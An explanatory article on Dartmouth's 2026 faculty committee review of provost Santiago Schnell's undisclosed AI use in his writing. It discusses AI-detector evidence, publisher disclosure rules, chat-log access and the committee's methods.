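# The Dartmouth committee's investigation of provost Santiago Schnell's use of AI in his writing (2026)

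## The provost, Dartmouth's AI programme and the two kinds of AI account

On 28 October 2026 Dartmouth College, the Ivy League university in Hanover, New Hampshire, announced in *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that its provost, Santiago Schnell, had resigned. The day before, a five-member, faculty-led committee had delivered its *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026). The committee found that he had used artificial intelligence (AI) to "meaningfully alter" his writing, had broken publishers' rules on AI and had not been forthcoming about it. It read the records of one AI service he used but never obtained those of his personal accounts, so it is unclear how far the evidence supports these findings.

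### Schnell and his office

Schnell is a mathematical biologist from Venezuela. He has a biology degree from the Universidad Simón Bolívar and a doctorate from Oxford, and he held faculty posts at Oxford, Michigan and Notre Dame, according to *Mathematical biologist Santiago Schnell to serve as next provost*, a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. Much of his research concerns how fast enzymes work. With the physicist Claudio Mendoza he developed the Schnell-Mendoza equation, which scientists use to measure enzyme activity. He became dean of Notre Dame's College of Science in 2021 and provost of Dartmouth on 1 July 2025. He succeeded David Kotz, a computer scientist who later chaired the committee that reviewed Schnell's use of AI.

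A provost is the senior academic officer of an American university, ranking below the president. In *Announcing Dartmouth's Next Provost*, Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock (2025), described the provost as "chief academic and budget officer", with oversight of the graduate and professional schools. The provost's office also oversees the curriculum and institutional policies and, according to Dartmouth's *Office of the Provost* page, is responsible for the university's "overall academic excellence and integrity". A provost who hides how he wrote a paper is therefore a bigger problem for Dartmouth than a professor who does the same, whatever the paper's merits.

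### Dartmouth's AI programme

Schnell's office also ran much of the university's work on AI. John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955, while an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, in a proposal for a workshop that met on campus the next summer. The university's leaders often invoke that history. Schnell inherited an AI plan, James Dobson's *Artificial Intelligence at Dartmouth* (2025), dated the day before he took office. Dobson, an English professor and special adviser to the provost on AI, made 22 recommendations, including AI literacy teaching in every degree programme and a corporate partnership with a major vendor of AI models.

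Dobson also described a divided faculty. Drawing on a May 2025 survey, he estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the faculty were "early adopters" and 20 to 25 per cent were cautious but open. About 60 per cent were hesitant and sceptical, and worried about what the technology would do to students' education.

That autumn a Faculty Leadership Group on Artificial Intelligence began meeting. It had fourteen members, from philosophy and management as well as computer science, and two of Schnell's vice provosts sat on it ex officio. Schnell wrote in a letter to colleagues, *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI*, that the group would advise deans and senior leaders on where AI could help Dartmouth's mission and where "deliberate restraint" was needed.

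Dartmouth's next step was a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Schnell told a general faculty meeting about it on 10 November 2025, and Amazon's *Dartmouth becomes first Ivy League institution to partner with AWS and Anthropic* (2025) dates the public announcement to 3 December. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that produces and edits text and computer code on request. AWS supplies computing. The agreement would give students, faculty and staff access to Claude for Education, a version for universities. The deal was nonexclusive, and Dartmouth (2025) noted that it already offered ChatGPT and Copilot, rival products from OpenAI and Microsoft. Schnell said in the announcement, "AI should strengthen, not short-circuit, human judgment and genuine learning."

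The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reported that some of the faculty were unhappy. More than 130 faculty members had publications named in a class action that accused Anthropic of infringing authors' copyrights to train Claude, a case the company had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The art historian Mary Coffey said she understood from members of the leadership group that they had heard of the partnership only after the decision. Schnell told the newspaper that the deal had started moving in earnest in July, his first month in the job, and that it would let Dartmouth lead on the "ethical use of AI" by writing guidelines for students and faculty.

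In May 2026 the university's information technology office issued guidelines asking people at Dartmouth to note when AI "materially contributes" to research, code or written work, according to The Dartmouth's *'Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer'* (2026). Three months later Schnell published an opinion piece in the Washington Post about AI cheating (the Post column). He argued for degrees that separate what students can do alone from what they can do with AI.

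So when journalists ran the column and his other writing through an AI detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether an AI wrote a text, and got high scores, people on campus complained of a double standard. Kathryn Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash*, reported that students and faculty were calling for his dismissal. She also cited a survey in which 65 per cent of chief academic officers said they used AI to draft messages to faculty, staff or students. By that measure, a provost using an LLM was not unusual. Schnell differed from other provosts in that he had helped to set the terms on which everyone else at Dartmouth used one, and had published in places that had rules about disclosing AI use to readers or editors.

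### Chat logs and who can read them

A chat log is the stored record of what a user asked an LLM and what it answered. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my Claude for Education account?* lists conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns among the possible contents of an export. If a writer uploads a draft and asks for a better introduction, the log contains the old introduction, the request and the new one, so anyone can compare them. A detector analyses only the finished text. The log doesn't show how much of the new introduction the writer used, if any. To find that out, one has to compare it with the published version.

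Whether an institution can get a log depends on whose account it is. An enterprise account, in this case Dartmouth's Claude, is one the institution supplies. The institution is Anthropic's customer and names an administrator, the "Primary Owner", to manage the accounts and their data. On Claude for Education, data exports are off by default, and the Primary Owner has to ask Anthropic to switch them on. On the Team and Enterprise plans, the Primary Owner can run an export from a settings menu, as Anthropic's *Export your organization's data* explains. Dartmouth announced Claude for Education, but its list of approved tools includes "Claude Enterprise Chat", so it is unclear which procedure applied. Under either one, the university can export the data without the user's help.

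These exports omit anything the user deleted beforehand, and Anthropic lets users of its commercial products delete chats at any time. Claude also has an "incognito" mode, which Dartmouth mentions to its staff as an extra layer of privacy. Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them for breaking its usage policy. So although an enterprise log is good evidence of the chats it contains, it is weak evidence that there were no others.

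Whatever Dartmouth can technically do, its Information Technology Policy, in force since 2018, treats information in a person's account as private by default but allows officials to look at it to run the network, comply with the law or "administer this or other Dartmouth policies". Employees' communications on Dartmouth accounts remain the university's property under its *Electronic Communications* policy (2016).

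A further policy, which Dartmouth (2019) announced as a way to build trust, sets conditions on access. Officials need authorisation and a legitimate institutional need, such as investigating a possible breach of Dartmouth policy. That need limits how much they may look at, and they may share it only with people who have a reasonable need to be involved. They must make reasonable efforts to notify the user, unless the law prevents it, and the university keeps a record of each access. The policy also provides for an oversight committee, which the provost appoints. President Beilock had asked the review committee whether Schnell's AI use would violate Dartmouth policy, which on its face fits the ground of a possible breach.

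The three policies don't fit LLM services perfectly, because they are older than those services and deal with accounts, communications and electronic information in general. The clearest link to AI is in the terms of Dartmouth Chat, a separate service that the university hosts itself. There, Dartmouth states that it handles all data under the access policy. Its list of approved AI tools has no matching statement for Claude. It would be strange if the policy covered Dartmouth Chat but not Claude, but the case for reading staff members' Claude logs rests on general rules about Dartmouth systems, not on a rule written for those logs.

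A personal account is an arrangement between the user and the AI company, so the university has no administrator on it and cannot order an export. The user can export the chat history. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes the procedure for ChatGPT, which takes a few clicks in the settings menu and up to seven days for the file to arrive. The file does not include chats the user has already deleted. An employer who wants the log has to ask the user for it. The committee asked Schnell for his, and he did not hand it over.

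This matters because Schnell named ChatGPT in public, while the committee read logs from Claude. His ChatGPT account could have been personal or institutional, since Dartmouth also sells licences for a ChatGPT workspace. But the committee referred to "personal LLM accounts that he used for his academic and public writings", which it could not see.

### Four uses of AI in writing

The arguments over Schnell's work depend on what "he used AI" means. An LLM can correct the spelling, grammar and punctuation of existing sentences. It can rewrite a passage, changing its wording, structure or order while roughly keeping its meaning. It can generate new text from a request or a few notes. It can also produce computer code or figures, which may be part of the evidence in a scientific paper. An author can use an LLM for all of these in a single 15-minute conversation.

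Publishers have different rules on AI use. Their trade body, the STM Association, issued *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* in September 2025 as a framework each publisher could use to write its own policy. Many of those policies ask for an AI disclosure, a statement of which tool the author used and for what.

Correcting language is the easy case, because authors have used spellcheckers for decades and readers can't tell from a corrected comma who did the thinking. The *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) don't require authors to disclose tools used for spelling, grammar and general editing. Wiley publishes ChemSystemsChem, where Schnell's sole-author article "Reaction Acceleration" (the chemistry paper) appeared in September 2026. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* also require no declaration for basic checks.

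The policies differ on rewriting. Elsevier separates basic checks from "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, from the University of Edinburgh, reproduces more relaxed wording that exempts "AI assisted copy editing" from declaration. It counts improvements to readability, style and tone as copy editing, even where they change the wording, provided that a human wrote the text and takes responsibility for the final version. The same AI edit could therefore require disclosure at one journal but not at another. Wiley's policy is also open to dispute, because it exempts "general editing" but requires disclosure when an author uses AI "to develop any portion of a manuscript", and a heavy edit could plausibly be called either. The committee's finding that Schnell used AI to "meaningfully alter" and "materially alter" his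 writing also concerns rewriting, because "alter" implies that a text already existed.

When an LLM generates new text, the worry is accountability. It can state something false, or cite a source that does not support the claim, in the same fluent prose as everything else, and the named author may not know enough about the passage to notice. Wiley therefore makes the author fully responsible for the accuracy of what the tool supplies and for referencing the work behind it. Even the relaxed copy-editing exemption does not cover "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation".

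Code and figures raise a different problem, since a mistake in them can change a paper's results without changing its prose. Wiley bars the use of generative AI to create, alter or manipulate original research data and results. According to UKSG's summary, *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use*, the publisher's newer guidance permits some conceptual illustrations but requires images used as evidence to be verifiably accurate. A graph drawn by a program that a model helped to write differs from a picture that a model makes up, because another scientist who has the data and the program can run it again and see whether the same curve comes out. That check is easier and more likely to happen if the paper discloses that an AI worked on the code.

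## August and September 2026: detector results raise the question

### Semafor's test of newspaper columns

The first public evidence about Schnell's writing came from a survey of newspapers unrelated to Dartmouth. On 25 August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller defended having used AI to write an opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, and the Journal's opinion editor later defended it too. On 26 August the news site Semafor published a test of how common this was, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026). Semafor had run 310 guest columns from the past month in the Journal, the Washington Post and the New York Times through Pangram, an AI detector. Pangram labelled 10 of the columns as AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated. Schnell's column in the Post was among the 10, with a score of 100 per cent.

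Later accounts give different numbers. The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), a blog post, counts 50 columns that "appeared to be written by LLMs", while Palmer reports 10 that Pangram labelled as at least 80 per cent AI-generated. Both figures come from Semafor's test. The 50 includes the partly AI-generated columns, and 80 per cent is the threshold above which Pangram labels a whole text as AI, not Schnell's score.

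The evidence for the 10 is stronger than for the 40. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram rarely labeled these essays "AI", but the error rate was much higher when its "mixed" label also counted as a sign of AI.

Schnell told Semafor that the column came from his own thinking and that he then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He added that there was evidence that detectors were "biased against non-native English speakers, such as myself".

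### The student newspaper's study

Semafor had tested one text by Schnell. Alex Klee and Isabela Pierry, reporters for the student newspaper The Dartmouth, tested more and published the results on 21 September in *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026). They found a median "AI-written" percentage of 96 for his 2026 publications. According to Palmer, there were nine such publications, including the Post column and two academic papers about mathematics.

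Because the median is the middle value, at least five of the nine texts scored 96 per cent or more. The median does not show what the other four scored, though The Floating Continent describes all nine as rated almost entirely AI-generated. It also does not mean that 96 per cent of everything he published in 2026 was AI-written, although some summaries make it sound that way.

The reporters also reviewed texts Schnell had published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That comparison could be the most useful part of the study because of the kinds of mistakes detectors make.

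Schnell answered the newspaper by email on 18 September, writing that he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization" and to work more efficiently. He said he developed the ideas, did the research, decided on the structure and prepared drafts himself, and that he reviewed the final text and took responsibility for it. The reporters ran the email through Pangram, and it scored 100 per cent.

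When they asked about this, he said he had "developed the substance and wrote a draft", then used an AI tool for language and clarity. He said he took several of its suggestions, "including reworded sentences", read the result through, made minor changes and sent it. "I am fully responsible for any text under my signature," he added. He also told the newspaper it was inaccurate to call the Post column "100% AI-written".

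### How Pangram works and how often it errs

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. An LLM writes by choosing likely next words, so these detectors treated it as a sign of AI if another language model could easily predict each word of a text. This method can mistake human writing for AI writing because people also write predictable prose, especially in formal genres.

According to The Dartmouth, which drew on the company's own description, Pangram's classifier is a neural network that the company trained on human-written and AI-written documents until it could tell them apart. It picks up whatever patterns separate the two sets, rather than working from a list of suspicious phrases. This makes it more accurate than a test of predictability, but also makes it hard to say why it flagged a given text.

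Pangram's percentage is its estimate of how much of a text is AI-generated. A score of 100 per cent means that Pangram classed the whole text as AI-generated. It doesn't mean that the result is certain, or that an AI supplied all the ideas.

The newspaper credited Pangram with "near-zero error" in its headline, a phrase that comes from an audit at the University of Chicago. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and had four LLMs write counterparts of similar length and content. They ran all the passages through Pangram, two commercial rivals and an older open-source detector. At a threshold of 0.5 on Pangram's scale from 0 to 1, it flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of the AI ones, depending on the model. At the loosest threshold, 0.1, it flagged two of the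 human passages, or about 0.1 per cent. The open-source detector flagged over 90 per cent of the human passages at most settings.

Finding no errors in 1,992 passages is consistent with a small error rate. If the true rate were 0.15 per cent, a sample of that size would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. The sample consisted of news articles, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, with no academic papers, so the result is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy on Schnell's mathematical writing than on his journalism.

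Later tests mostly agree with the audit. A Pangram spokesperson gave Semafor a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found almost exactly that rate for a newer version, Pangram 4, which flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty using the LessWrong corpus*, Ruby (2026) picked 1,226 pre-2020 passages from the discussion forum LessWrong that seemed likely to trigger Pangram, and got no false positives.

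At these error rates, it's very unlikely that most of Semafor's 10 columns were false positives. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce, on average, 0.3 false flags among 310 human-written columns.

But the count could easily be too low. Software called a "humanizer" rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages rewritten by one such tool, but Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tried another in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), and over 96 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts escaped detection. Some of the 260 columns that passed Semafor's test may have had more help from AI than Schnell's did.

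### Nine flagged texts by one author

Suppose that Schnell had written all nine of his 2026 texts without any AI, and that Pangram flagged all nine. How unlucky would he have been? Take the audit's rate of 0.1 per cent at the loosest threshold, since a rate of zero would make a false flag impossible by definition. If the errors were independent, the chance of nine in a row would be

0.001⁹ = 10⁻²⁷,

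or one in a billion billion billion.

That number isn't credible, because multiplying the rates wrongly assumes that false flags on texts by the same person are independent. Such texts share vocabulary, sentence structure and often a subject. If something in Schnell's prose caused Pangram to flag one text falsely, it would probably cause false flags on others.

In the extreme case, one author in 1,000 has a style that Pangram always flags, and it never flags anyone else. The average false positive rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that it flags all nine texts by a randomly chosen author is one in 1,000, the same as for a single text. The real figure for nine human-written texts by one author is somewhere between one in 1,000 and 10⁻²⁷. The audit can't narrow that range because it reports errors by genre, not by author.

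In addition, the reporters chose to test Schnell because Pangram had already flagged his column. If one author in 1,000 had such an unlucky style, a search through columns by 310 different authors would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one. Once Semafor had found that author, testing eight more of the author's texts would produce eight more flags without adding any new information.

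Schnell's papers from before November 2022 are a useful comparison because they are by the same author, with the same first language, and predate ChatGPT. If Pangram mistakes his usual style for AI, those papers should score high too. If they score low and the 2026 texts score high, something about his writing changed, and the obvious candidate is the tool he says he used.

Low scores on the older texts would still leave some questions open. Pangram may have trained on old published papers labelled as human, which would make it more accurate on them than on new work by the same person. Whitcomb (2026) raises this problem about a similar test in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, although he firmly supports Pangram. A 2015 research paper on enzymes is also a poor match for a 2026 newspaper column, and co-authors may have written parts of the older papers. The Floating Continent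 suggests that people who read a lot of LLM prose may start to write like it. That might raise a score slightly, but it seems unlikely to explain a median of 96 per cent.

### Are detectors unfair to non-native writers?

Schnell's objection about non-native speakers has a basis in research. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that detectors were more likely to label English text as AI-generated when a non-native speaker had written it. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences. This makes their prose more predictable, and many detectors of the time measured predictability.

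More recent work suggests that the false positive rate for non-native speakers depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on non-native speakers' manuscripts from a professional editing service, dated 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of AI. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged nearly everything, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models assign to a text, flagged almost nothing.

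The service had kept each manuscript from before and after a native speaker edited it, so Park and colleagues could also measure how the editing affected the scores. It raised one detector's false positive rate by 7.4 percentage points and lowered another's by 9.1. Style can therefore change a detector's results even when the author and the content stay the same. Pangram was not one of the 13 detectors, so these results can't be applied to it.

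There is less evidence on Pangram itself, but it is favourable. Karr and colleagues ran it on 306 abstracts of academic papers published between 2013 and 2015, and it flagged none of them. Non-native English speakers presumably wrote some of the abstracts, but the researchers did not analyse those separately. Whitcomb cites a test in which the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024. It flagged none of those either, although an article in the same publication had argued that detectors are biased against African writers.

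I would not call this proof that Pangram treats every second-language writer fairly.

None of these tests isolated academics who, like Schnell, write in English as a second language. His own papers from before ChatGPT are a better test for him than any average, because Schnell, a native Spanish speaker, was writing in a second language then too. The objection also matters less once an author has said that he used AI. A biased detector would be a serious problem for someone who wrote every word unaided, but Schnell never claimed to have written the Post column or the email without AI.

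### Polished or generated?

How much the AI had done remained in dispute. Schnell said he wrote drafts and the AI improved them. A high Pangram score is compatible with that, but also with him giving an LLM a few notes and publishing what came back.

The experiment by Karr and colleagues is the best evidence on this point. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each of 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. For one version, the model edited the abstract to improve its prose, with no other context. For another, it did the same with the full article as context. For the last, it wrote a new abstract from the article without access to the original. The table gives the share that Pangram 3.2 flagged.

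| Version of the abstract | 2013–15 papers | 2023–25 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% |
| AI refined the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| AI refined it with the article as context | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| AI wrote a new one from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% |

Pangram was good at detecting AI use but bad at distinguishing polishing from generation. The 14.9 per cent of recent originals it flagged may include abstracts that really did have AI help. It flagged newly generated abstracts only 1.2 to 1.5 times as often as refined ones. If polishing and generation were equally likely beforehand, a flag raises the probability of generation to between 55 and 60 per cent. Nine flags don't add much to that, because someone who polishes everything in the same way will keep getting flagged.

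For the "refined" drafts, the model was instructed to improve the prose and make at least some changes, and was not limited to correcting grammar. The study therefore shows that Pangram often flags a human draft after an AI has rewritten it, but not that it flags one in which an AI has only corrected the punctuation.

Pangram's researchers designed their EditLens models to estimate how heavily an AI has edited a text, rather than to classify it as human or AI. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector for mathematical writing, reports results for them. On one set of passages, the stronger EditLens model flagged 8 per cent of those with extremely minor AI polishing, 13 per cent with minor polishing and 65 per cent with major polishing. On another set, it flagged 71 per cent of polished passages and 76 per cent of rewritten ones.

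These results are for EditLens, not for the scores the journalists published, but they support the same conclusion. Light corrections seldom set off a detector and heavy ones usually do, while heavy polishing and outright rewriting look nearly alike to it. A score of 100 per cent for a whole column is therefore hard to explain by a grammar check and a few refined arguments. It is consistent with an AI either rewording most of the sentences or writing them in the first place.

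If Schnell's follow-up was accurate, the email of 18 September was a human draft that scored 100 per cent after an AI had reworded it, as the findings of Karr and colleagues would lead one to expect. The score would look the same if the follow-up was inaccurate, so only the draft or the chat log could settle how the email was written.

Some commentators read too much into the scores. Warner (2026), in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, cautioned that small changes to a text can move Pangram's verdict from fully AI to fully human, but also wrote that the 100 per cent scores suggested a step towards "fully automated text production". Automated production may explain those scores, but so could a reworded draft. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector score as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation. The committee that later reviewed Schnell's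 writing did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to decide how much he had used AI.

### Calls for his dismissal

Few people on campus waited for that kind of evidence. Eli Moyse, a senior studying government and creative writing, wrote in the student newspaper that Dartmouth should fire Schnell. According to Warner, Moyse found it hypocritical of the provost to use AI to produce a column about students cheating with AI, and called his actions an "insult".

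Other contributors to the newspaper's opinion pages also took up the case, and saw Schnell's column as one more reason to oppose an AI programme they already disliked. The summary of one piece, listed alongside The Dartmouth's *We Must Not Surrender in the Search for Truth*, describes Schnell's "inexcusable actions" as a symptom of the administration's "fetishization of AI". Another contributor dismissed as "product placement" the argument President Beilock had made that month in her Atlantic essay "Why I Want More AI at Dartmouth".

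By late September some faculty had joined the students in calling for Schnell's dismissal. Warner thought Schnell might survive, given how publicly the president had embraced AI. Warner's column appeared on 24 September, and Beilock convened the committee the next day.

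## 25 September to 27 October: how the committee worked and what it was refused

On 25 September 2026 President Beilock convened a five-member advisory committee. In her public remarks she asked it for "a rigorous, objective review" of Schnell's use of AI, "measured against the criteria of the publications to which he submitted his work". Dartmouth's published report lists the four questions she put to the members about what he had published since joining the university in July 2025:

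1. Did he meet the publications' requirements on AI use and disclosure?
2. How did he use AI in his academic and published writing?
3. Was he honest about it?
4. Would his use of AI violate Dartmouth policy?

On 25 September, Beilock asked for answers by 21 October. The committee sent her its report on 27 October. The report is eight pages long, according to *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026).

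### The members and their independence

David Kotz, the chair, is a computer scientist who was provost from 2021 until Schnell succeeded him. In August 2023 he emailed professors to encourage them to set explicit guidelines on generative AI for their courses, but let them decide what those guidelines should be, according to The Dartmouth's *College encourages professors to establish GenAI guidelines* (2023).

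Hany Farid, another computer scientist, is best known for methods of detecting doctored images. Dartmouth College's *Featured Speakers*, a page for an AI conference it held at the end of October, lists him among scholars who study AI's impact, "both positive and negative". Peter Orner directs the creative writing programme, and Lindsay Whaley chairs the linguistics department. Odette Harris is a professor of spinal cord injury medicine at Stanford and a Dartmouth trustee.

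The committee's mix of expertise suited the job, because two computer scientists could follow Schnell's exchanges with an LLM about code, and a writer and a linguist could judge how much an edit had changed a text. Nobody on the committee specialised in chemical kinetics, the subject of the chemistry paper, so it was poorly placed to say whether AI had made the science better or worse, but Beilock hadn't asked it to.

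The committee called itself independent, and Beilock used the same word in Dartmouth's announcement of 28 October. Its members were not on Schnell's staff, but the review was not independent of Dartmouth. Beilock convened the committee, wrote its questions, set its deadline and received its report. She had announced Schnell's appointment the year before and argued in a national magazine for more AI at the university. She had also received one of the statements the committee had to assess, an email Schnell sent her on 22 September.

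There is little sign that Kotz, who chaired the review, resented Schnell for replacing him as provost. Schnell didn't push him out. According to Dartmouth College's *Preparing for a Provost Transition*, Kotz had already stayed on for an extra year before stepping down, and he planned to return to research and teaching after a sabbatical. His tie to the president is a more serious concern. He had served as her provost, and in the same message she wrote that she had benefited greatly from his "steady leadership" in her first year.

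Harris's position raises a different problem, because trustees are responsible for the university as a whole, including its reputation, and the president answers to them. Trustee representatives also sat on the committee that searched for a new provost in 2024 and 2025, so the board, though not necessarily Harris, had helped to choose the man whose conduct she was reviewing. The Dartmouth reported that the search committee's chair, the government professor Brendan Nyhan, wrote afterwards that Schnell "won us over from day one".

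A board or a president might want either to protect a recent appointment or to be rid of an embarrassment quickly. The other four members were Dartmouth professors, and Schnell was still their chief academic officer while they investigated him, which if anything gave them a reason to be lenient. A panel from other universities would have avoided most of these problems but taken longer to assemble. Beilock also called the committee "faculty-led", which is more accurate than "independent".

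How much this matters depends on the finding. Any reader of a log could check whether it contains a request to rewrite an introduction. But people with different loyalties could disagree about whether Schnell was "forthcoming" or fell short of a general standard of conduct. The committee also used its judgement in choosing which prompts to quote, and readers of the report have only those prompts.

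### How the committee chose which texts to review

Schnell had published at least 30 pieces of writing since July 2025, and his CV listed seven more as forthcoming. The committee decided it could not review them all in the time it had, so it narrowed the list in stages.

The committee first excluded the forthcoming work and anything of which Schnell was neither the sole nor the lead author. This avoided a problem with joint papers, where any author could have pasted a paragraph into an LLM without the person who filled in the submission form knowing. The committee also considered only writings where it could "readily" ascertain both his AI use and a breach of a publisher's or Dartmouth's policy.

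Among the writings that remained, it concentrated on those that met three conditions:

- When Schnell submitted the text, the publisher had a rule that barred AI use or required authors to disclose it.
- Schnell's own communications or his Claude logs indicated that he had used AI on his research or writing.
- The published text had no AI disclosure, or an incomplete one.

The committee found that Schnell had broken publishers' rules in "at least two instances", the chemistry paper and the Post column.

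This is a reasonable way to look for violations. It applies the policy in force at submission, so nobody is blamed under a later one, and it leaves out publishers that had no AI policy to violate.

But once a text meets all three conditions, the main question left is whether the rule covered that particular kind of AI use. The committee was therefore looking for texts in which Schnell seemed to have broken a rule, so the two violations can't be used to estimate how often he broke such rules.

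Using its method, the committee would find two violations by each of three hypothetical provosts who behaved very differently. Each has published 30 texts, all with publishers that require disclosure of AI use. The first used AI on two texts and disclosed it in neither. The second used AI on all 30 and disclosed it in none, but used a personal account that the committee never saw for 28 of them. The third used AI on all 30 and disclosed it properly in 28.

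Two out of 30 is about 7 per cent, which is a minimum for Schnell. To estimate the true rate, the committee could have examined ten of the 30 texts, chosen at random, including any with a proper disclosure. It would also have needed the records of every AI account he had used for them. Without those records, a text he had edited only with ChatGPT and never mentioned in an email could not meet the condition about records of AI use. By withholding logs, he limited which texts the committee could consider as well as what it could find out about them.

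The method also suits some of Beilock's questions better than others. One clear breach is enough to show that Schnell did not always meet publishers' requirements, and may be enough to raise a problem under Dartmouth policy. But the question of how he used AI in his writing covers all 30 texts, so a few chosen for their problems can answer it only in part.

Leaving out the texts with proper disclosures could have been unfair to Schnell on the question of honesty. A missing statement in the chemistry paper would look more like carelessness than concealment if he had disclosed his AI use correctly in ten other articles, and worse if he had never disclosed it anywhere. These two cases could not be distinguished from the selected texts alone.

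The summary above Palmer's article states that the review helped to determine that Schnell "overused" AI, but Beilock had not asked the committee how much AI use is too much. If a journal allows any amount of AI editing with disclosure, an author can use AI to edit every sentence and still comply by disclosing it.

### Why it used no detector

In the opening paragraph of its report, the committee says it did not use Pangram or other AI tools to determine whether, or how much, Schnell had used AI. It also says its members did not use AI to draft the report, which is the kind of disclosure they criticised Schnell for omitting.

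The paragraph gives no reason for avoiding detectors, but there are several good ones. Once the committee had a log of Schnell asking Claude to correct the files of his paper, a score estimating how much of the paper an AI had written would have added little. A detector also couldn't have resolved the questions Beilock had asked, because publishers' rules often depend on the kind of help an author got, and Pangram is bad at telling AI-edited drafts from AI-generated text, as the tests of polished abstracts showed.

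Schnell had already complained that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers, and other universities shared the concern. Higher Ed Dive reported that an MIT committee had called detection software imperfect and warned that it could discriminate against these speakers and neurodivergent students. Palmer noted that experts consider detectors potentially unreliable. If the findings had relied on Pangram, much of the later argument would have been about the software.

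The detector evidence was stronger than Schnell's objection implied. The student newspaper ran his writing from before ChatGPT's release through a detector, which classified it as human-written, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). His usual style as a second-language writer is therefore unlikely to have triggered the detector in 2026.

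The committee could have used a detector without treating its scores as evidence. Running 30 texts through Pangram takes little time, and the scores might have shown which texts deserved a closer look. But the committee would still have needed logs, drafts or an admission to establish what Schnell had done in each case, and it may have had none of these for most of the 30. High scores that nobody could follow up would have left him under suspicion with no way to clear himself.

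### Not a disciplinary hearing

The committee found that Schnell "fell short" of the standards in three Dartmouth policies, but said it was not following the procedures for complaints under those policies or recommending disciplinary action. This fits the wording of Beilock's last question, which was whether Schnell's AI use *would* violate Dartmouth policy.

Formal misconduct procedures usually give the accused written charges, a chance to answer the evidence and a way to appeal. An advisory committee can work faster because it doesn't have to provide these things. This committee's conclusion that Schnell fell short of a standard is the considered opinion of five people who compared his conduct with the policies, not a ruling that he committed an offence under them.

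The report describes the committee's requests to Schnell but mentions no power to enforce them, so the committee depended on his cooperation for anything in a personal account.

### What evidence it had

Schnell did provide his Dartmouth-issued laptop for inspection. A laptop can hold dated drafts, downloaded files and browsing history. A complete draft of the Post column, saved before he first asked ChatGPT about it, would have been strong evidence for his claim that he wrote the column and then refined it.

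The laptop would not normally hold the text of any chatbot conversations, because a chatbot that runs in a browser usually stores them on the AI company's servers. The browser history might show that someone opened ChatGPT on a particular afternoon, but not what they asked. The inspection also could not reveal what Schnell did on a phone or a home computer. The committee's account of the chemistry paper cites the Claude logs and his emails, but nothing from the laptop. Schnell did cooperate by handing over the laptop, although it belonged to Dartmouth, so this was a smaller concession than giving up a personal device would have been.

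The enterprise Claude logs were the committee's strongest evidence. They recorded Schnell's requests in his own words, written when he presumably did not expect a committee to read them. The committee concluded from the logs that he had used Claude on the text, code and figures of the chemistry paper.

The review covered everything since July 2025, but Dartmouth did not announce its partnership with Anthropic until late that year. Unless Schnell had early access, the enterprise logs probably contain little or nothing from his first four or five months at Dartmouth. They also could not show what he did in ChatGPT, except where he mentioned it to Claude.

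The committee could also read emails in which Schnell described his AI use. It quoted two, one sent to Beilock on 22 September and one sent on 6 October, during the review, to the journal that published the chemistry paper. The emails are good evidence of what he told people and when, which the committee needed to answer the question about honesty, but they are weaker evidence of what he had done, because he wrote both after the student newspaper's article, when he had a reputation to defend. They were most useful where they covered the same work as the logs, because the committee could then check his description against the record.

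### What it did not get

The committee asked for the logs of the personal LLM accounts that Schnell had used for his academic and public writing, and he did not provide them. The report's wording, "did not, upon request, provide", leaves open whether he refused, ignored the request or no longer had them.

These records mattered most for the Post column, because ChatGPT was the tool he said he had used on it. If the conversation was in a personal account and he had kept it, it should have shown whether he pasted in a finished essay and asked for corrections, or typed a few notes and asked for an essay. It could have cleared him of the more serious suspicion. The records were also relevant to the chemistry paper, because he told the journal he had used ChatGPT on it, and one of his prompts to Claude mentions a ChatGPT draft of his response to the reviewers.

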